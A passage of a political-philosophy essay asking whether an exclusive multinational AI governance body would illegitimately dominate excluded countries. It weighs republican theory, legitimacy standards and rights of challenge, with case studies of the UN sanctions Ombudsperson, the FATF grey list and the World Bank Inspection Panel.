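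This makes sense as a safety measure, because one departure could restart the race. A republican would want the reverse, because a small member most needs a way out when the body has no rival and there is nowhere else to get chips or models. Finke does consider the members' interests, ranking the preservation of sovereignty second among four aims for such conditions and warning that a state with too little sovereignty is more likely to break the agreement.

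A right to leave can also fail because other states decide whether a departure counts. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. Yet when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a very similar clause about extraordinary events, its withdrawal took effect. Few people regret that North Korea met resistance, but a small country with a better reason to leave an AI agreement could expect some of the same treatment. Under MIRI's draft, it would presumably also lose the right to own AI chips, which only parties have.

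Easy exit is hard to combine with safety. If governments could leave without penalty, one could join, buy chips, learn what it could, and then leave to train the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Some penalty for leaving is reasonable when the activity is dangerous enough. But the higher the penalty, the less the right to leave restrains the body, and the more a member needs a real say in its decisions.

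### Can unequal votes be fair?

Pettit's "imbalance problem" is that states differ so much in size and strength that it is unclear what an equal share of control would be, and a strong state may get its way whatever the rules are. If each country had one vote, each Tuvaluan would count for more than 100,000 Indians, because Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to population would correct this, but would give India and China about a third of the total between them.

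Penrose's square-root rule in voting theory lies between the two. Suppose a country has *n* voters who vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one voter tips the national result is proportional to 1/√*n*. If the country's power on an international board is proportional to √*n*, each citizen's influence on the board is proportional to √*n* × 1/√*n*, which is the same in every country. India has about 25 times as many people as Kenya, so it would get about five times Kenya's votes. Real voters do not vote independently and at random, and the rule does not help people whose government holds no real elections. Still, it shows that votes can be unequal for a reason that a small country could accept.

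Forethought's 52 percent for the United States has some basis in population, since Americans make up about 45 percent of the founders' combined population. With 45 percent, though, the United States would have to persuade at least one other founder on every question. The square-root rule would give it about 26 percent if applied only to the nine founders, and far less if applied to the whole world.

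A defender will say that the United States brings most of the computing power and would refuse to take part in a body it could not lead. That may well be true, and it affects whether an exclusive body is the best that anyone can get. But a strong bargaining position gives others no reason to regard the result as fair. Pettit does not insist on strict equality everywhere. He notes, apparently without concern, that international agencies make some concessions to history and power, such as the permanent seats that five countries hold on the UN Security Council.

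Pettit puts his hopes in two other things. The first is public reasons. People who argue about policy for long enough come to share standards, such as prosperity or the rule of law, even if they disagree about how to apply them. A democracy's citizens can then force their government to disavow any policy that conflicts with these standards. Someone who loses a vote under these conditions can put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. Pettit wants international bodies to find similar standards that all their members can recognise, and to keep to policies and procedures that fit them. Otherwise, he warns, they may dominate their own members.

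Forethought's draft would have the founders state some standards that outsiders could appeal to, such as the benefit of all humanity and a fair share of new resources. Within a state, such standards have force because voters can dismiss a government that ignores them, but nobody outside the founding countries could dismiss the board. Outsiders would also need to know what the board had decided and why before they could argue from these standards. A project that guarded the secrets of AGI could fairly refuse to publish much of this.

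If nobody can dismiss the board, fear of shame has to be the main restraint on it. Finke expects that the great powers would keep to an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, since little else would bind them. But Finke adds that a reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. If the project could one day make almost everything its members wanted, it would gain little economically from being seen as fair in Kenya or Brazil, so giving public reasons would restrain it least when it had the most power over others.

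Pettit also hopes that economically weaker states will combine, because he thinks they may need to resist stronger states together and not just rely on international bodies, which the strong may unduly influence. A bloc of excluded democracies led by India, Brazil and France would be hard for the founders to ignore, because together its members have large markets, a good deal of electricity, and many of the engineers who build AI. The bloc could refuse to sign unless all its members received votes.

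Such a bloc is hard to keep together. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to hold out for better terms. If all ten hold out, each gains 10. A country that signs at once gains 6 whatever the others do, and one that holds out gains nothing if any other signs. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will do so is above 60 percent. If they decide independently, each must be about 94 percent likely to hold out, because 0.945⁹ is roughly 0.6. The founders could break the bloc by offering a little extra to the first country to sign.

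Countries can coordinate their decisions by negotiating as one, as the European Union does on trade, or by signing a treaty that penalises any member who makes a separate deal. These arrangements take years to build. A coalition that forms after most of its members have accepted good standing would have to persuade them to give up benefits they already enjoy. Pettit's remedy therefore has a much better chance if the weak states organise before the project makes its first offers.

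### States that cannot govern alone

All of this treats states as the units that should have control. Gädeke counts Mark Rigstad among the republicans who have paid more attention to cross-border domination. Rigstad objects that Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can secure its citizens' freedom on its own. He also thinks Pettit recognises domination only where an identifiable agent imposes it, deliberately or through negligence, and so misses domination that results from the structure of the world economy.

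Artificial intelligence illustrates Rigstad's worry. Making an advanced chip takes machines, materials and factories from several countries, and no country controls the whole process. A Kenyan hospital might depend on an American model running on Taiwanese chips in an Irish data centre, and a change in any of these places could shut down its booking system. If nobody planned this dependence, it is hard to say who dominates the hospital. Giving Kenya a vote on an AI body's board would not remove the problem, because its government would still lack the engineers and suppliers to do anything different.

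Rigstad's criticism is less damaging to Pettit's later work. Pettit wrote in 2016 that social structures can make it easier for some people to dominate others, and that a remedy will often have to start with those structures. He also thought that international regulation might be essential to national democracy. The criticism doesn't weaken the objection to an exclusive AI body either, since a board with a voting rule is about as identifiable as an agent can be. But it does call into question whether equal control of the board would be enough to make outsiders free.

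Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni pay more attention to this in their account of a free state, which Pettit and Gädeke both cite. They hold that a state is free only if its citizens control it and no outsider dominates it. Gädeke cites them on the harm that states suffer when nobody regulates the world economy, and on regional organisations as a counterweight to the most powerful states. Unlike Gädeke, they accept one exception for failed or oppressive states, whose basic non-domination outsiders may sometimes infringe to reduce domination overall.

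On this view, being left alone does not make a state free. A government that stayed out of every AI agreement and kept all its legal powers might still be unable to stop a foreign company from running most of its public services. Gädeke argues that a state can give up exclusive authority over some of its affairs without losing sovereignty, if it gains an equal part in institutions that can control the powers it faces. An AI body with inspectors in Nairobi might therefore make Kenyans freer, if Kenya had as much say over the inspectors as Canada did.

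## Do good results, or worse alternatives, justify the body?

According to premise 4 of the objection, an institution is illegitimate to the extent that it dominates people. Someone who accepts the other premises can still defend an exclusive AI body by pointing to its results, in three ways that people often confuse. They might claim that a body needs only good results to be legitimate, which would make premise 4 false. They might concede that the body is illegitimate but claim that its results are worth the domination. Or they might claim that people would be even more dominated without it, which is a republican argument.

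Suppose the body issues an order that stops a reckless company in Brazil from training a dangerous model. If good results make the body legitimate, Brazil has a duty to obey the order. If good results only outweigh the domination, the body is right to give the order but may have no general claim to Brazil's obedience. If the body reduces domination overall, Brazilians are freer under it than they would be at the mercy of the company.

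### Can results give a body the right to rule?

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow or at least not obstruct them. These reasons hold whatever a particular rule requires. For example, club members who agreed to the club's rules have such a reason to follow even a rule they find silly.

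Buchanan and Keohane think an institution should not have to be fully just to be legitimate. People disagree so much about global justice that they could never jointly support an institution if each insisted that it be fully just, and the world cannot become more just without effective institutions. Buchanan and Keohane also reject global democracy as a test of legitimacy, because no worldwide political community exists that could sustain it. Their own standard has three parts.

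- Democratic states that respect rights must continue to consent to the institution.
- The institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights. It must also provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and its conduct must roughly match its professed goals and procedures.
- It must give outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and they must be able to contest its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

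The last part is there because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank was traditionally very accountable to its biggest donors, and more accountability of that kind could have made matters worse for borrowers. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic examine the car. A project that guards the weights of a superintelligence has a better reason for secrecy than the seller, but outsiders still cannot know what they are getting.

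Forethought's project would do well on benefits if it prevented a catastrophe, but badly on contestation, because outsiders could not challenge its decisions. Its defenders could invoke an exception that Buchanan and Keohane allow. An institution that lacks one or two of the qualities in the second part of the standard might still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, the situation without it would be grim enough, and it had the resources and political will to correct the fault. Human extinction is certainly grim enough. But the exception does not mention the third part of the standard, and without contestation outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the founders had the will to correct anything. Buchanan and Keohane also had weaker bodies in mind, which generally do not wield coercive power. A body that could impose an embargo on nearly all trade should presumably have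 to meet a higher standard.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, makes a more direct case for results. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that one agent has legitimate authority over another under two conditions. First, the subject must comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by not following them. Second, acting correctly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

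Suppose Kenya's regulators can tell a safe training run from a dangerous one 80 percent of the time, and the project's experts 95 percent of the time. Kenya would then do better to defer to the project, even in some cases where its own regulators disagreed. Lefkowitz adds that Kenya would owe this duty to the people it might otherwise endanger, not to the institution. This makes the duty easier to accept, since Kenyans could obey for the sake of everyone on Earth without owing the nine founders anything.

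Lefkowitz thinks international law can meet Raz's first condition fairly easily, because national politicians know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens. But the politicians in the founders' governments would have the same incentives, so the argument works much better for a body that corrects national bias than for one that a few nations control.

Raz's other condition limits the authority to questions that are more important to get right than to decide for oneself. Whether a model could help terrorists make a virus is such a question. It is much less obvious that Kenyans should defer to someone with better judgement about what an AI tutor tells their children about colonial rule. Forethought's project could influence both by controlling the model spec. On Raz's account, the project could have authority over safety but would have little over the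 other matters the spec covers.

Kenya would also need a way to find out that the project was right 95 percent of the time. Lefkowitz recognises this problem and answers that institutions that meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard give their subjects evidence of good faith. He says people may rightly suspect that institutions that don't meet it serve the interests of powerful states. The most careful versions of the argument from results therefore require the means of contestation that Forethought's draft leaves out.

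In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) accepts that good results can support some authority, such as that of courts and bureaucracies in a democracy, but considers it weaker than authority based on treating people as equals. If an institution tends to do good, he asks, why not obey it only when its orders are good? Raz can answer that people often cannot tell which orders are good. Christiano then imagines George, a chemist who secretly opposes the Nazis. They ask him to run a chemical weapons factory, and he accepts because a more committed scientist would produce the weapons faster. He can keep the post only by treating their orders as binding. George therefore acts better by treating the Nazis as an authority, but they have no right to command him.

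Lefkowitz's work suggests a partial answer. He says that people under a deeply unjust state may do best by treating its laws as binding, but that they do not do so because they think the state is better at judging what justice requires. George does not think this of the Nazis either. If recognising an authority requires trusting its judgement, then a government that follows the project's rules only to avoid an embargo is not recognising the project's authority. The founders could not then cite widespread compliance as evidence that they had a right to rule.

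### Can the results be worth the domination?

The claim that results outweigh domination is simpler and, for AI, stronger. People who die in a catastrophe lose their freedom too. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, lowering its annual probability by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths in the first year. Few republicans would give up that reduction in risk to get a country like Kenya a vote on the body's board.

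Republicans can agree that the body should act while denying that it has a right to rule. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may seize the wheel, and the others should let him steer. But this does not entitle him to take everyone to a destination he prefers, and he must let go once the bus has stopped. Christiano made the same distinction about unjust states in an earlier book, which Lefkowitz quotes. He argued that people may be right to comply without question when disobedience would have terrible consequences, even if the authority is illegitimate.

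Even if countries have other reasons to obey the project, its legitimacy matters when Kenya thinks a decision is mistaken. If the project were legitimate, Kenya would have a reason to comply simply because the project had made the decision. If the project is illegitimate but its safety work does more good than harm, Kenya has to consider what disobeying would do. Breaking a ban on dangerous training could start a race, so Kenya should keep to the ban even if it thinks the threshold is too low. Buying chips for a hospital against the project's rules might endanger no one, in which case Kenya would have no safety reason to refrain.

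The two views also differ on how outsiders may treat the body. Buchanan and Keohane say that people should support legitimate institutions, or at least not interfere with them, and owe their officials a kind of impersonal respect. They add that to call an institution legitimate but flawed is to say that critics should reform it rather than reject it. A republican may also prefer reform, since abolishing the body could be disastrous. But on the republican view, outsiders would not wrong the founders by organising against them and withholding cooperation on other matters, as long as they did not weaken the safety rules. The founders would have to keep showing that each of their powers was necessary.

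### How much safety depends on denying a challenge?

Outsiders who object to an exclusive body may not want to abolish it, only to be able to challenge its decisions. Whether safety is a good reason to refuse them this depends on how three arrangements compare, which I illustrate below with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe each year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 2% | 18.3% |
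| A body that outsiders can challenge | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| A body that outsiders cannot challenge | 1% | 9.6% |

The unchallengeable body lowers the annual risk by 1 percentage point, and the challengeable one lowers it by 0.9 points. So 90 percent of the safety benefit comes from having a body, and 10 percent comes from denying outsiders the right to challenge it. In general, if the annual risk is *n* with no body, *c* with a challengeable body and *u* with an unchallengeable one, the share of the benefit that remains when outsiders can challenge the body is (*n* − *c*) ÷ (*n* − *u*).

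The remaining 10 percent is still a lot. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a tenth of a percentage point means 8 million deaths a year on average. Someone sure of these figures might reasonably deny the challenge, but nobody could be sure of them, because estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. The founders would also have an interest in believing the estimates that freed them from scrutiny.

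The table also leaves out the danger that the body becomes a tyranny. If putting the body beyond challenge added 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and such a dictatorship would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the added risk would cancel the whole advantage of denying a challenge.

The founders' case would be stronger with other figures. If a right of challenge raised the annual risk to 1.5 percent, half of the safety benefit would depend on denying that right. At 1.9 percent, nine tenths would, and above 2 percent a body open to challenge would be worse than no body. The risk might rise that far if any country could suspend enforcement for months while a dangerous training run continued, or if hearings exposed the model weights, though some rights of challenge would reduce speed and secrecy much more than others. The comparison also depends on the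 risk without the body. If that were only 1.2 percent, the body would lower it by 0.2 points without a right of challenge and 0.1 points with one, so the right would remove half of a much smaller benefit.

The right to challenge might also reduce the risk. Outsiders could notice mistakes the founders missed, and governments with a fair hearing might be less inclined to steal model weights or race in secret. If a challengeable body brought the risk down to 0.9 percent, there would be no safety reason to deny that right.

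The comparison's weakest assumption is that governments would be equally willing to create either body. Suppose the United States had a 50 percent chance of joining an unchallengeable body and a 40 percent chance of joining a challengeable one, and that neither would exist without it. The expected reductions in risk would be 0.5 and 0.36 points, so insisting on the right to challenge would still preserve 72 percent of the benefit. But if the chance of the United States joining a challengeable body fell to 10 percent, insisting would preserve only 18 percent. Outsiders might then sensibly accept a body they could not challenge, but they would do so because a powerful government had refused anything better, not because the right was dangerous.

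### Would the alternatives be more dominating?

The third defence is that the body would reduce domination overall, because powerful AI may be coming whatever anyone does, and somebody will control it. Forethought compares its preferred coalition with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits formally; perhaps a larger lead, and so more time to pause | More bureaucratic, so it might fall behind or make dangerous mistakes; secrets harder to keep |
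| Regulated private companies | More likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing; perhaps better security | More centralised, so power could be concentrated and abused; less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; no risk of deadlock among the Security Council's permanent members | A weaker claim to legitimacy; China would probably stay out, and might then race or fight |

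A republican can agree that the coalition is better than an American project. Eight other governments would have some power to resist an American president who wanted to misuse the technology, which would give some protection to Kenyans as well as Canadians. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that weak states have less to fear from powerful states acting within international institutions than from those acting outside them. But they were describing institutions in which weak states are members, and usually the majority, whereas most weak states would be outside Forethought's project.

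The comparison with private companies is harder to settle. Forethought fears that a company would align its AI to the chief executive, who might outwit or collude with the board and become a dictator. Even if this did not happen, power would lie with the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the company's government to step in eventually, in haste and without allies. But rival companies give customers alternatives, which a monopoly is designed to prevent. MacAskill himself lists concentration of power among his main hesitations about the coalition when he compares it with well-regulated companies. A coalition with a monopoly would probably increase domination if several companies kept pace with one another, but reduce it if one company was about to pull far ahead of the rest. Nobody can yet say which case applies, because nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be.

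A UN-led project would give today's outsiders the largest say. Besides its feasibility, Forethought worries that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, only 31 percent did. This is a reason for concern, but the survey was about people's own countries, and a Kenyan who wants a strong leader at home may strongly oppose having one in Washington.

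Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar comparison, ranking private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. Belfield does not rank a UN-led project, and considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable. He uses "legitimate" to mean that people widely accept a project's process as fair and that the project shares its benefits broadly. None of the seven qualities measures whether people outside the alliance have any control.

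Neither comparison includes a coalition that outsiders could challenge. That option matters most for the objection, because a coalition could be the best arrangement in the table and still dominate people more than necessary.

### One ruler, a hundred million or eight billion

If Forethought is right that replacing one ruler with a coalition increases the number of people included by eight orders of magnitude, and that widening the coalition to the whole world adds only about one more, the coalition would secure most of the gain from global democracy. Forethought uses this number as a measure of moral diversity because it is concerned here with how well the long-term future goes.

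Counting in orders of magnitude makes some sense for that purpose, because the first thousand people to join a discussion bring many new moral views, while the hundred-millionth probably repeats what others have said. But diversity also depends on who the people are. A thousand people drawn by lot from the whole world might hold a wider range of views than 760 million people in nine mostly rich countries.

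Control by those who are ruled does not work in the same way. A Kenyan who has no say does not gain one because somebody in Ohio holds the same opinions. Each person subject to the power has a separate claim, so the natural measure is the share of people who have some control. The two measures give very different results for Forethought's nine founders:

| Measure | One ruler | Nine founders | Whole world |
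|---|---|---|---|
| People represented | 1 | 760 million | 8.2 billion |
| Progress from one ruler to the whole world, in orders of magnitude | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of people represented | Almost 0% | 9% | 100% |

Even 9 percent is too high, since the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. But a headcount is also unfair to the coalition, because it ignores differences in the degree of domination. A dictator could ruin Kenya on a whim, while a coalition might need several governments to agree, each with courts, newspapers and elections. Kenyans would have no more control over the coalition than over the dictator, but the coalition would be less able to do whatever it liked to them.

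Forethought also argues that most beings with moral status would be unrepresented either way, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That may be true, but the difficulty of representing them is a poor reason to leave out people who could speak for themselves, such as Kenyans, who can vote on a treaty today.

### Equal power or a common authority?

If the aim is to reduce domination overall, an exclusive body is only one of several possible means. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood (2015) follows Pettit in distinguishing two general strategies. One is "reciprocal power", in which every state becomes strong enough to defend itself against the others, and the other is "constitutional provision", in which a common authority protects them all.

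Wood considers an old proposal by the Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher, who thought that a country with forts in its mountain passes could defend itself but not conquer anyone. Tanks and aircraft, unlike forts, can move, so they can also be used to attack, and research into defending computer networks also helps those who attack them. Secure borders would not protect a poor country from economic pressure either. Equalising states thoroughly would require breaking up large ones against their people's will, which would itself be domination, so Wood concludes that the strategy defeats itself.

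The project could try to equalise power by giving every government a copy of its AI model's weights, which would be much simpler than dividing a country. But poor countries would still lack the computing power to make full use of the model, and a government could use it to find weaknesses in its neighbour's networks as well as its own. Sharing the model would also put a dangerous system in the hands of nearly 200 governments, which would undo much of the safety benefit.

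Wood therefore favours a global state. It would give all countries the same rights, enforce those rights reliably, protect every country from severe poverty, and let each country contest decisions. He thinks a voluntary league would not be enough because its members could leave and nobody could force them to respect one another's interests. Forethought's project would have much of the enforcement power Wood wants, but it would not give countries the equal rights or the right to contest decisions that are supposed to make such power safe.

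Many republicans fear that a global state would be an even greater source of domination. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, explains that republican institutions have three aims that often conflict: to avoid concentrating too much power, to bring informal power under institutional control, and to support active, vigilant citizens. Ronzoni thinks these aims do not settle whether the world should have cosmopolitan institutions, remain a world of states, or adopt something else, so the choice requires balancing them carefully.

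An exclusive AI body would serve the second aim well, because it could restrain companies whose decisions now affect everyone and a race that no single government can stop. But it would do this by concentrating power, and however closely citizens of excluded countries watched it, they could do nothing about what they saw. A right of challenge would help with both problems while keeping the controls on companies, so Ronzoni's balance seems to favour adding one unless it would greatly reduce safety.

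*How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni 2024) develops a position between a global state and the present order. Ronzoni argues that everyone has a claim against everyone else not to be dominated, but that the best way to meet these claims is to strengthen states so that their citizens can govern themselves. This still requires demanding international rules, such as limits on the movement of capital. She calls the model "demoicratic", meaning that several peoples govern together on some matters without becoming a single people.

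For AI, this could mean setting common rules on dangerous training and helping each country keep enough engineers, computing power and alternative suppliers to run its own public services. That would leave countries less exposed to the project than a share of its profits would. But it would take years, and an intelligence explosion might happen sooner. In her earlier essay, Ronzoni notes that one advantage of gradual reform is that it is a reversible experiment. Countries might also be able to reverse the founding of an AI body at first, but not once the body could defeat anyone who tried.

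### Emergencies

The founders could reply that an emergency leaves no time for balancing or for hearing objections. The Roman republic sometimes appointed a dictator to deal with a crisis, but normally for no more than six months. Julius Caesar broke with this practice when he became dictator for life in 44 BC, and the republic did not recover.

An emergency can justify acting before anyone has heard a challenge, but only for as long as waiting would be dangerous. If inspectors find an illegal training run that will finish on Friday, the body may have to shut it down before then. That does not justify denying the country concerned a hearing the following month.

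Forethought wants its arrangement to be explicitly interim because people will be better at designing a government for a world with AGI after more thought and with AGI's help. This is a sensible reason for a time limit, but the limit in the draft treaty is long. If governments signed in 2028 and AGI arrived in 2035, the interim rules could last until 2040. Twelve years is a long time for an emergency measure, and the project might become too powerful to resist in the last five. The voting shares would be fixed so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital citizens. Forethought admits that the shares could in time become very disproportionate, which is another reason to keep the interim period short.

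A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the founders can't agree on what should replace their powers, since otherwise they could keep those powers by failing to agree. If every power lapsed on the deadline, the race might restart immediately, and the founders could use that threat to win repeated extensions. It would be safer for the limits on dangerous training to continue and for only the body's exemption from challenge to expire.

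## Have rights of challenge made exclusive bodies answerable?

Forethought's draft treaty gives outsiders no way to challenge the project's decisions. Some existing bodies allow challenges, and their records give some idea of how effective such a right is. A right of challenge helps to answer the objection only if someone outside the deciding group can use it to force a change, not just complain.

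Three bodies have fairly long records: the UN Security Council, when it sanctions suspected terrorists; the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering; and the World Bank.

### The Security Council's terrorist list

A committee of all fifteen Security Council members keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every UN member must freeze the assets of anyone on the list and refuse them entry, and under the UN Charter this duty takes priority over other treaties.

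The Council first sanctioned a named individual, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, quote a senior UN official's recollection that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had expected the targets to be mostly political figures, but after the attacks of September 2001 the sanctions committee added many private individuals, who had no standing before it. From 2002 they could ask their own government to raise the matter with the government that had proposed the listing, but this did not help anyone whose government was unwilling. In 2006 the Council set up a "Focal Point", an office in the UN Secretariat to which people on the list could complain directly. The office passed their requests on to the committee without judging their merits, and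 only the committee could act on them.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001, could not sue the Council. But the European Union had frozen his assets under its own regulation, so he asked the EU's courts to annul it. He lost in 2005. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in his favour and gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him, read his comments, and put him back on the EU's list the same year.

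Kadi sued again, and in 2010 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the new regulation too. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that the judges found the Commission's hearing superficial because Kadi had seen none of the information against him beyond the summary. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013), the General Court held that its review had to extend to the evidence. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed with the support of thirteen member states, and lost in July 2013. The journal note *Commission v. Kadi* reports that by then most of the stated reasons were detailed enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for the allegations he disputed.

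These judgments could not remove Kadi from the UN list, but they worried the Council because its sanctions work only if governments carry them out. Biersteker and van den Herik describe a fear at the time that European states would stop enforcing the sanctions on their court's orders, and that other countries would then feel less bound by them. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, whom the UN Secretary-General appoints, to investigate requests from people on the terrorist list. The committee removed Kadi on the Ombudsperson's recommendation in 2012, eleven years after listing him and some months before the last judgment.

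### The 2011 rule

At first the Ombudsperson could only advise. The committee decided by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could keep a person on the list. In 2011 the Council reversed this rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the sanctions now end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. If the members disagree, any of them may refer the case to the Council, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides.

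A hypothetical example shows how much the change could matter. It assumes that each of the fifteen members is 90 percent likely to want to keep a person on the list, and that they decide independently. Under the old rule, all fifteen had to agree to remove the person, which would almost never happen. Under the new rule, all fifteen have to agree to keep the person, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. The person would therefore come off the list about four times in five, despite the committee's hostility. Real governments consult one another and could refer the case to the Council, so the true effect is probably smaller.

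Neither the committee nor the Council has ever overridden a recommendation to remove someone from the list. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) counts 105 requests that had completed the whole procedure by 28 March 2025. The committee granted 72 of them (69 percent) and refused 33, removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

The dates of individual cases fit the rule closely. The Ombudsperson presented a report on Lionel Dumont on 23 December 2024, and Dumont came off the list sixty days later, on 21 February 2025. His case took nearly fourteen months in all. In two other recent cases, the committee refused the request on the day it heard the report.

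The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now. Some petitioners may have cut their ties with terrorists since the committee listed them, so the success rate does not mean that 69 percent of the original listings were mistakes. People with strong cases may also be more likely to apply. The office suspects that in some regions few people apply because few have heard of the procedure.

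Petitioners see less of the evidence than the EU's judges wanted Kadi to see. The Ombudsperson interviews them where possible, but the full reports are confidential, and petitioners receive a redacted copy only after the decision. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, but cannot compel anyone to share it. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued in 2012 that the reviewer should be more independent and make final decisions. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, defended the existing system as the best that governments would realistically accept.

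The office is also fragile. Fifteen governments have never overturned the Ombudsperson's recommendations, but the Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on the UN's budget. In one recent case the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, had to cancel interviews because the UN had no money for the trip, though it found the money later. Malanjum resigned in March 2025, with effect from October. The office's mandate also expires every few years unless the Council renews it, so a permanent member could in principle end the office by vetoing the renewal.

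This is a real but limited gain by the republican standard. A petitioner still has no say in appointing the Ombudsperson or writing the rules, but can start a process that no single government on the committee can veto.

Most people and organisations under UN sanctions have no access to this process, because the Council listed them for reasons other than terrorism, such as their part in a civil war. They still have to use the Focal Point. The Council strengthened the Focal Point in July 2024, after more of these people had begun to sue, but Biersteker and van den Herik think a legitimacy deficit remains.

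### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989. It has about forty members, but it sets standards for nearly every country and publishes lists of those that fall short. Its "grey list" covers countries that have serious gaps in their controls on money laundering and have promised to close them by agreed deadlines. In February 2024 the FATF added Kenya, which is not a member, to this list.

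Because the FATF judges governments, it resembles an exclusive AI body more closely than the terrorist list does. Its grey list works rather like the loss of good standing under Forethought's plan, though the penalties are much less formal. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) notes that the FATF imposes no official sanctions on grey-listed countries. These countries may still suffer economically, because foreign banks and investors read the list.

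Kenya could say a good deal before the FATF listed it. It belongs to a regional group associated with the FATF, and a government under evaluation can comment on draft findings and meet the reviewers. Kenya also knows the case against it, since the standards, the evaluation and the remaining steps of its action plan are all public. But the FATF's members make the decision, and a government that thinks they misjudged it cannot ask anyone independent to review it. U4 Helpdesk credits grey-listing with driving successful reforms, so the system may well achieve its purpose, but a country gets off the list mainly by doing as the FATF asks, which usually means completing the action plan and letting assessors confirm this on a visit.

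How much power this gives the FATF depends on how much a listing harms a country's economy, and studies disagree. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites research on 2010 to 2015 that found a fall of about 16 percent in cross-border bank liabilities. A later study using machine learning found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Its separate estimates for direct, portfolio and other investment add up to 9.5 percent, so the 7.6 percent total is only approximate.

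*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, calls the earlier evidence mixed and sometimes weak. Much of that evidence relies on annual figures, which cannot isolate what happens when the FATF announces a listing. Investors may also start to withdraw during the evaluation, and other events in the world economy may move money at the same time, both of which can hide part of the effect. The study adds that it is unclear whether a listing is a shock in its own right or mostly repeats what investors already knew.

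This uncertainty bears on the charge of domination. If investors would have avoided a country with weak controls anyway, the FATF has less power over that country than the country's ministers fear. If the listing itself drives investors away, the FATF's members can impose a heavy cost on a non-member country by agreeing to publish its name. And if investors start to withdraw money during the evaluation, a right to appeal after the listing would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

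Fear of a listing can matter even if the actual cost is small. In a report for the German development agency GIZ, Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021) observe that stories about economic harm have been used strategically. A finance minister who believes the higher estimates will probably change the law to avoid the list, whether or not those estimates are right.

The FATF has sometimes responded to complaints that its lists hit poor countries too hard. In October 2024 it announced that it would focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and give the least-developed countries more time to prepare. That was probably an improvement for some outsiders, but the members could reverse it at a later meeting.

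### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's three-member Inspection Panel, which dates from 1994, was the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation, according to The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026). It hears complaints from people who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own rules. They do not need their government's permission to complain, so the Panel is open even to those whose government does not represent them.

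By May 2026, the Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints, about six a year, concerning projects in 56 countries. The Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that it received eight new requests in the 2025 financial year and registered six.

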